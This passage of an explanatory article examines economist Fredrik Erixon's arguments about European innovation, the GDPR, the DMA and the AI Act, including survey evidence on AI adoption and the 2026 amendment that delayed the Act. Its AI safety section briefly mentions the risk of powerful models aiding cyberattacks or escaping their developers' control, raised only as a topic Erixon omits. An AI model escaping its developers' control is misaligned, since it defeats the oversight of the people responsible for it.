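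The last possibility is that new technology takes time to pay off. American factories needed about forty years to get much out of electricity, because they had to be rearranged around electric motors. When Japan SPOTLIGHT raised this, Erixon replied that computers date from well before the 1990s and had already paid off in that decade, and that Japan was using factory robots in the 1960s. His reply works for older technology but not for modern AI, which was only a few years old when he spoke. The delay theory is also close to his own, since in both a technology pays off only after firms reorganise and invest. They differ over whether the wait is normal or has grown longer because of bad owners, managers and rules. The book shows that business has become less dynamic, but it lacks the comparison it most needed, of how long old and new technologies took to spread.

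Erixon and Weigel's concern about incumbents has nonetheless gained ground. Philippe Aghion, whose data undercut the case against institutional owners, shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. The Society of Professional Economists (2025) notes his and Peter Howitt's warning that vested interests can stop capitalism from being fully innovative. Frey, known for the 47% estimate, has come closer to sharing Erixon's concern. In his recent book, reviewed in Shaastra's *Innovate or perish*, he asks whether stagnation may be coming just as AI takes off.

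### Other books

*The Innovation Illusion* is by far the best documented of Erixon's books. His biographies give only the subjects of the earlier ones, without titles or years, which is too little to describe their arguments reliably. IMH announced that his next book would be *Saving Liberalism for the 21st Century*, on the challenge to open societies from populism and other ideas. It does not seem to have come out under that title.

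## Commentary on EU digital rules and artificial intelligence

*The Innovation Illusion* lists complex regulation as one of four causes of slow innovation, and Erixon has kept writing about it. Since the European Commission proposed its new digital laws in 2020 and 2021, he has argued that they cost Europe much more than officials admit. He first wanted the EU to adjust the laws to suit small firms, but by 2025 he wanted it to repeal the AI Act and write a better one.

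### Costs beyond compliance

While the DMA, its companion law the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the AI Act were still proposals, Erixon, Guinea and colleagues called the Commission's economic analysis of them "grossly inadequate" in *After the DMA, the DSA and the New AI Regulation*. The Commission had counted what firms would spend directly on compliance, but Erixon and his co-authors expected much larger costs from firms changing what they sell, where they invest and whether they try to grow. They accepted that the laws would probably bring real benefits, including stronger competition and more trust in AI.

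To see which countries would bear the wider costs, they then compared EU members on how far their economies depend on data and digital skills, and on how restrictive their existing rules were. Small firms and small economies fared worst. They expected the open economies of northern Europe to suffer most because they had specialised in digital business, and thought small firms in central and eastern Europe might lose access to markets altogether. They suggested lighter rules and taxes for small firms, and lower corporate taxes in small countries.

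Although the DMA binds only the largest platforms, Erixon and Oscar Guinea, an economist at ECIPE, argued that digital regulation can also hurt small firms in an article for Dumont, Blockx and colleagues' *Overregulation in the EU?* (2024), an issue of the journal EconPol Forum. They treat data and digital skills as "endowments", the modern equivalent of land, labour and capital. Rules that restrict an endowment change what a country's firms are good at, which in turn changes trade, investment and the mix of old and young companies. Large firms can process data in-house, but small ones have to buy the service, so they suffer when regulation makes it more expensive or drives it off the market.

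The article's data come mostly from productivity accounts. In 1990 an hour of work produced about $53 in both the EU and the United States, but an American hour now produces nearly $15 more. Erixon and Guinea link this gap to investment. In the late 1990s both economies put 4–5% of non-residential investment into computing and communications equipment. By 2015–2020 the American share had risen by almost 16 percentage points and the European share by 3. They also calculate that digital services added six times as much to growth in the United States as in 12 EU countries, though they left out years when the contribution was negative.

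They made no new estimate of what regulation had done. For that they relied on other economists' studies of the GDPR, which found that:

- two years after the law took effect, EU firms stored 26% less data than American ones and had cut their computing by 15% relative to them
- the number of new apps fell by half
- the mix of firms shifted towards older and bigger companies

These findings are the best evidence in Erixon's writing on digital law. The GDPR was partly meant to reduce data storage, so that result isn't a harm in itself, but the loss of new apps is harder to defend. However, the investment gap is older than the law, which has applied only since 2018. According to the FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, but AI Is Everywhere* (2026), an op-ed from a Saudi-based foundation, Bruegel has similarly objected that European research and development had been declining for decades before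 anyone could blame digital rules.

Erixon and Guinea admitted that the AI Act, the DMA and the DSA were too new for any evidence, but predicted "similar effects" to the GDPR's. That is a big step, because the GDPR covers personal data that almost every firm holds, while the AI Act's strictest duties apply to a list of uses. Erixon and Guinea also write that the EU "completely disregarded" the behavioural costs, but their own table shows that the Commission had recognised, for example, that the AI Act might push firms from high-risk to low-risk applications and reduce investment in advanced AI, though it hadn't quantified this.

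### Diffusion and the Nordic example

In *Boosting the Use of AI in Europe* (2025), Erixon wrote that two ideas had beguiled EU policymakers: regulation and "sovereignty", the wish to depend less on foreign technology. He granted that both had their uses, but thought Europe's big AI problem was diffusion, or getting businesses, organisations and people to use the technology. He wanted the EU to address this instead of adding more rules. He was applying the argument of his 2016 book to AI.

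Erixon's model was the Nordic countries. He mapped Europe by its specialisation in high-value data services, its fast-growing firms, its data suppliers per head and its research in data services, and the Nordics did well on all four. Danish and Swedish workers also produce more per hour than American ones. Erixon gave six reasons for the Nordic countries' success. They concentrate on adopting technology, and they use it intensively because they are too small to compete on scale. They also specialise, let new firms displace old ones, keep their markets open to foreigners and cooperate well around new ideas.

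Other sources confirm that the Nordics are ahead. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI use in Europe and America, found that 9% of Swedish firms used AI to produce goods or services in 2025, the highest share in Europe. *Reducing double regulation of AI boosts Europe's competitiveness* (Sand, 2026), from the Swedish technology industry, similarly claims that Sweden ranks second in Europe for the share of companies using AI.

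The six reasons are plausible, but Erixon's maps show only that Nordic digital business is strong, not why. He also doesn't say which Nordic policies the French or Italian government should copy.

The example is also awkward for his case against EU law. Denmark, Finland and Sweden apply the same GDPR as Italy, and he and his colleagues had expected northern economies to suffer most from the newer laws. Most of the difference between Sweden and Italy must come from something other than EU regulation, though the Nordic countries might be even further ahead with looser rules.

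### Cancelling the AI Act

In September 2025 Gabriele Mazzini, who had led the drafting of the AI Act at the Commission, turned against it in an interview with the Neue Zürcher Zeitung. *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, a post on Silicon Continent, a blog about the European economy, quotes him at length. Mazzini said that after ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers came under "enormous time pressure" and added rules for general-purpose models to a nearly finished law. He wanted the EU to stop the Act and undo the parts already in force, or change it substantially.

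Erixon, in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, replied that he had been saying much the same for years. But he thought the faults went deeper than the general-purpose rules. The Act tries to protect people's rights through a law about one technology, and that technology keeps changing. On this point Silicon Continent supports him, since the strict rules for AI in schools, for instance, were in the draft before ChatGPT. (Erixon dates the ChatGPT scare to early 2024, but OpenAI released it in November 2022 and negotiators had agreed the Act by December 2023.)

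By then Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, and the Danish government both wanted a pause. Erixon found two good arguments for one. The first was that many firms didn't understand what the Act required, and the standards meant to explain it weren't ready. The second was that a pause might signal to investors that Europe was a good place to build and use AI. He thought that a year or two was too short for either purpose and that a delay wouldn't improve the text. The law professor Thibault Schrepel reached the same conclusion in The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025), arguing that a fixed definition of AI will go out of date however broad it is.

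Erixon proposed reviewing every EU law that affects data and AI. He described regulation as an "ecology" in which the GDPR, the Data Act, the DMA and ordinary consumer law compound each other's effects. The experience of people who have to comply gives this view some support. Interviewees for the white paper *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) complained most about overlaps between the AI Act and the laws on medical devices, machinery and finance, and small firms often couldn't tell which rules applied to them.

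Erixon added a "hunch" that delaying or changing the AI Act alone would have little effect on technology or the economy, a sensible caution that he dropped within months.

### The companies that left

Erixon took a much angrier tone in two columns for Encompass in spring 2026. In *Europe's competitiveness problem is a technology problem*, published in March, Erixon and Guinea (2026) argued that the EU was wasting its time on heavy industry. American spending on research and development was 77% higher than the EU's by 2021. Most of the gap in company research spending was in services, which made up 43.5% of that spending in the United States in 2023 and 15.3% in the EU. They named the GDPR, the DMA and the AI Act as the laws that had most damaged Europe's digital economy, and wrote that the AI Act had "dulled many innovative projects" before it applied.

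A month later, in *Europe's AI overregulation*, Erixon (2026) reported his tally of European AI companies that had left because of overregulation since the EU approved the Act in spring 2024. By March it had reached 74. A member of the German tech community who heard him mention this at an event asked around a network of start-ups and reported 136 that had left in 18 months. Erixon stressed that these firms had moved everything abroad, including their development work.

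The column doesn't list the companies behind these numbers, so nobody can check whether they left or why. Start-ups have always moved to America for its investors and customers, and a founder who leaves for the money may still complain about regulation. Europe has thousands of AI start-ups, and without a baseline for departures, 136 in a year and a half could be unusually high or normal. The second count comes from one person's contacts, who knew what he was looking for, and it may include many of the same firms as the first.

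Leaving wouldn't free most of these companies from the Act. *The EU AI Act*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the law applies to AI sold or used in the EU, even if the system runs on computers elsewhere. A start-up that moves to San Francisco escapes it only by giving up its European customers. The duties for high-risk systems, the heaviest in the Act, had also not yet taken effect. Erixon himself called the departures "quite a feat" for a law that was not fully in force. Firms can act before a law takes effect, but the early date should have made him more suspicious of the number.

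The tally is also hard to reconcile with the hunch, because if the AI Act alone drove out 136 companies in 18 months, changing it should matter a great deal.

Erixon's better evidence is a Bloomberg interview in which Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, said that much of the company's €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden. Busch is a named source discussing a specific sum, but he also had an interest in pressing for looser rules while the EU was rewriting them.

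The rest of the April column is about the DMA, which Erixon called "mostly" a "nothingburger". He wrote that platforms had spent a lot on compliance but most users had kept their old habits. In March he had counted it among the three most damaging laws and said that companies were holding back new services from Europe as a result. A law can have small benefits and still do a lot of damage, so the two verdicts don't flatly contradict each other, but they give very different impressions of how much the DMA changed.

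Erixon thought enforcement had drifted from how platforms behave to how they design and even price their products, and that officials let the DMA override privacy and cybersecurity rules. He didn't think the law itself necessarily needed reform. He wanted the Commission to follow Japan and justify its decisions with evidence of their effects, a good standard that his own count of departing companies doesn't meet.

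### Why Europeans use less AI

The tally covers companies that build AI, but why European workers use AI less is more relevant to Erixon's argument about diffusion. Bick and colleagues studied this in detail, surveying workers in the United States, Germany, Britain, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands, with about 5,000 responses per country in 2025 and 3,000 in early 2026. In the 2026 survey, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their job, compared with 32% of Europeans.

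To explain the gap, they split it into two parts:

*A(country) − A(US) = [X(country) − X(US)] × β(US) + X(US) × [β(country) − β(US)]*

Here *A* is the share of workers who use AI, *X* is the mix of workers and firms (age, sex, education, occupation, industry and firm size), and *β* measures how strongly each characteristic is associated with AI use. The first part is the gap that would remain if Europeans with a given job and background used AI as often as similar Americans, and the second part is the rest of the gap.

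The gap averaged 10.9 percentage points across both survey rounds, and the first part accounted for 6.1 points, or 55%. Bick and colleagues then added one more characteristic, whether the employer encourages staff to use AI. With that included, the model accounted for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six European countries, and 67% in Britain. Among workers whose employer provided no AI training or tools, 47% used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10% if not.

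The model does not include regulation. That doesn't rule it out as a cause, because a manager who worries about the GDPR may well tell staff to avoid chatbots, and Erixon and Guinea would add that regulation helped shape Europe's mix of industries in the first place. Encouragement is also nearly the same thing as the adoption it is meant to explain, since firms that already use AI are the most likely to promote it. Brookings wrote in its summary, *Mind the gap* (2026), that management practices drove the major part of the gap. This is a stronger claim than the study makes, as its authors call their evidence correlational.

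Still, two of the country results are hard to explain if regulation is the main cause of the adoption gap with the United States. Sweden is under EU law, yet its mix of workers and firms accounts for its entire gap. Britain has no AI Act, although it kept its version of the GDPR, and it still trails the United States by seven points.

The study offers much stronger support for Erixon's view that diffusion matters. Workers reported that AI saved 2.3% of all working hours in the United States and 1.4% in the European countries. Across European industries, ten percentage points more AI adoption was associated with roughly two to five points of extra productivity growth over the periods ending in 2024. If that relationship is causal, which nobody has shown, slow adoption is already reducing Europe's productivity growth considerably.

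### AI safety and the case for the Act

Erixon writes very little about the risks of AI. He mentions AI safety once in the diffusion post, as something people assume regulation promotes. In the reply to Mazzini, he relays the view that many in the EU "freaked out" over ChatGPT. He comes closest to taking a position on the risks when he remarks in the same post that market, risk and consumer rules already regulate many forms of AI output.

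The European Commission, by contrast, says on its *AI Act* page that existing law is not enough, because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision. A rejected job applicant, for example, may have no way to tell whether the system treated them unfairly. The Commission also expects people to use AI more if they trust it. Erixon and his co-authors accepted the point about trust in their early study, but the columns do not mention it.

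He also doesn't discuss the dangers of the most powerful models, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or escaping their developers' control. The AI Act's general-purpose chapter requires developers of such models to assess and reduce serious risks. Erixon wants to replace the Act with a better law, but doesn't say whether it should keep those duties. In the April column he borrowed a phrase from the 19th-century economist Frédéric Bastiat, "what is seen and what is not seen", to complain that officials ignore the start-ups they drive away. He doesn't consider the accidents that rules prevent, which are also unseen.

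Some critics think the Act does too little. FII Institute notes that the Act put ordinary chatbots among the lower risks, though they have since led to lawsuits over copyright and claims of psychosis. Bieker and Nolan (2026), in *European AI FOMO*, accuse the Commission of abandoning its emphasis on fundamental rights for fear of missing out on AI. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, gave the Act lukewarm support in IAPP's *Navigate 2025* (2025), calling it "very far from perfect" but a welcome attempt. He could accept a delay, but feared that a long one would make the law lose momentum.

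*Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), from CERRE, another Brussels think tank, frames the disagreement more usefully. Regulation can help innovation where dominant firms suppress competition, or where it pushes companies to compete on safety and trust. It does not help if it raises the cost of what firms already do and leaves them no workable alternative. Erixon assumes the AI Act does this, but most of its high-risk rules have not been in force long enough, if at all, for anyone to know whether he is right.

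### The 2026 amendment

Erixon wrote in April 2026 as though the EU had already paused the AI Act, but Parliament had only adopted its negotiating position, by 569 votes to 45, as Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* reported. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The governments approved it on 29 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026). The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July.

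The amendment mainly delays the rules for high-risk systems. Rules for uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring are delayed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. According to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment rolled back nothing that was already in force. It also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

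*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, from the same guide, describes a less noticed change that may be the most important one for Siemens. The EU moved machinery to a "sectoral approach", so manufacturers will deal mainly with machinery law and less with two overlapping sets of rules. That answers part of Busch's complaint. Sand welcomed the end of some double regulation but wrote that the position of medical technology and radio equipment was still unclear.

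The official reason for the delay was close to Erixon's first argument for a pause. The European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament briefing updated in October 2026, reports that by then they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

He was also right about what a pause would and wouldn't achieve. The EU chose a delay of little more than a year and left most of the Act's design unchanged. In the legal commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said Brussels had only bought itself time. The wider review that Erixon asked for may come from the Commission's Digital Fitness Check, a separate evaluation of EU digital law. ICLE, an American law and economics centre that shares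 many of his criticisms, sees it as a chance to examine how the laws work together, which the Omnibus did not attempt.
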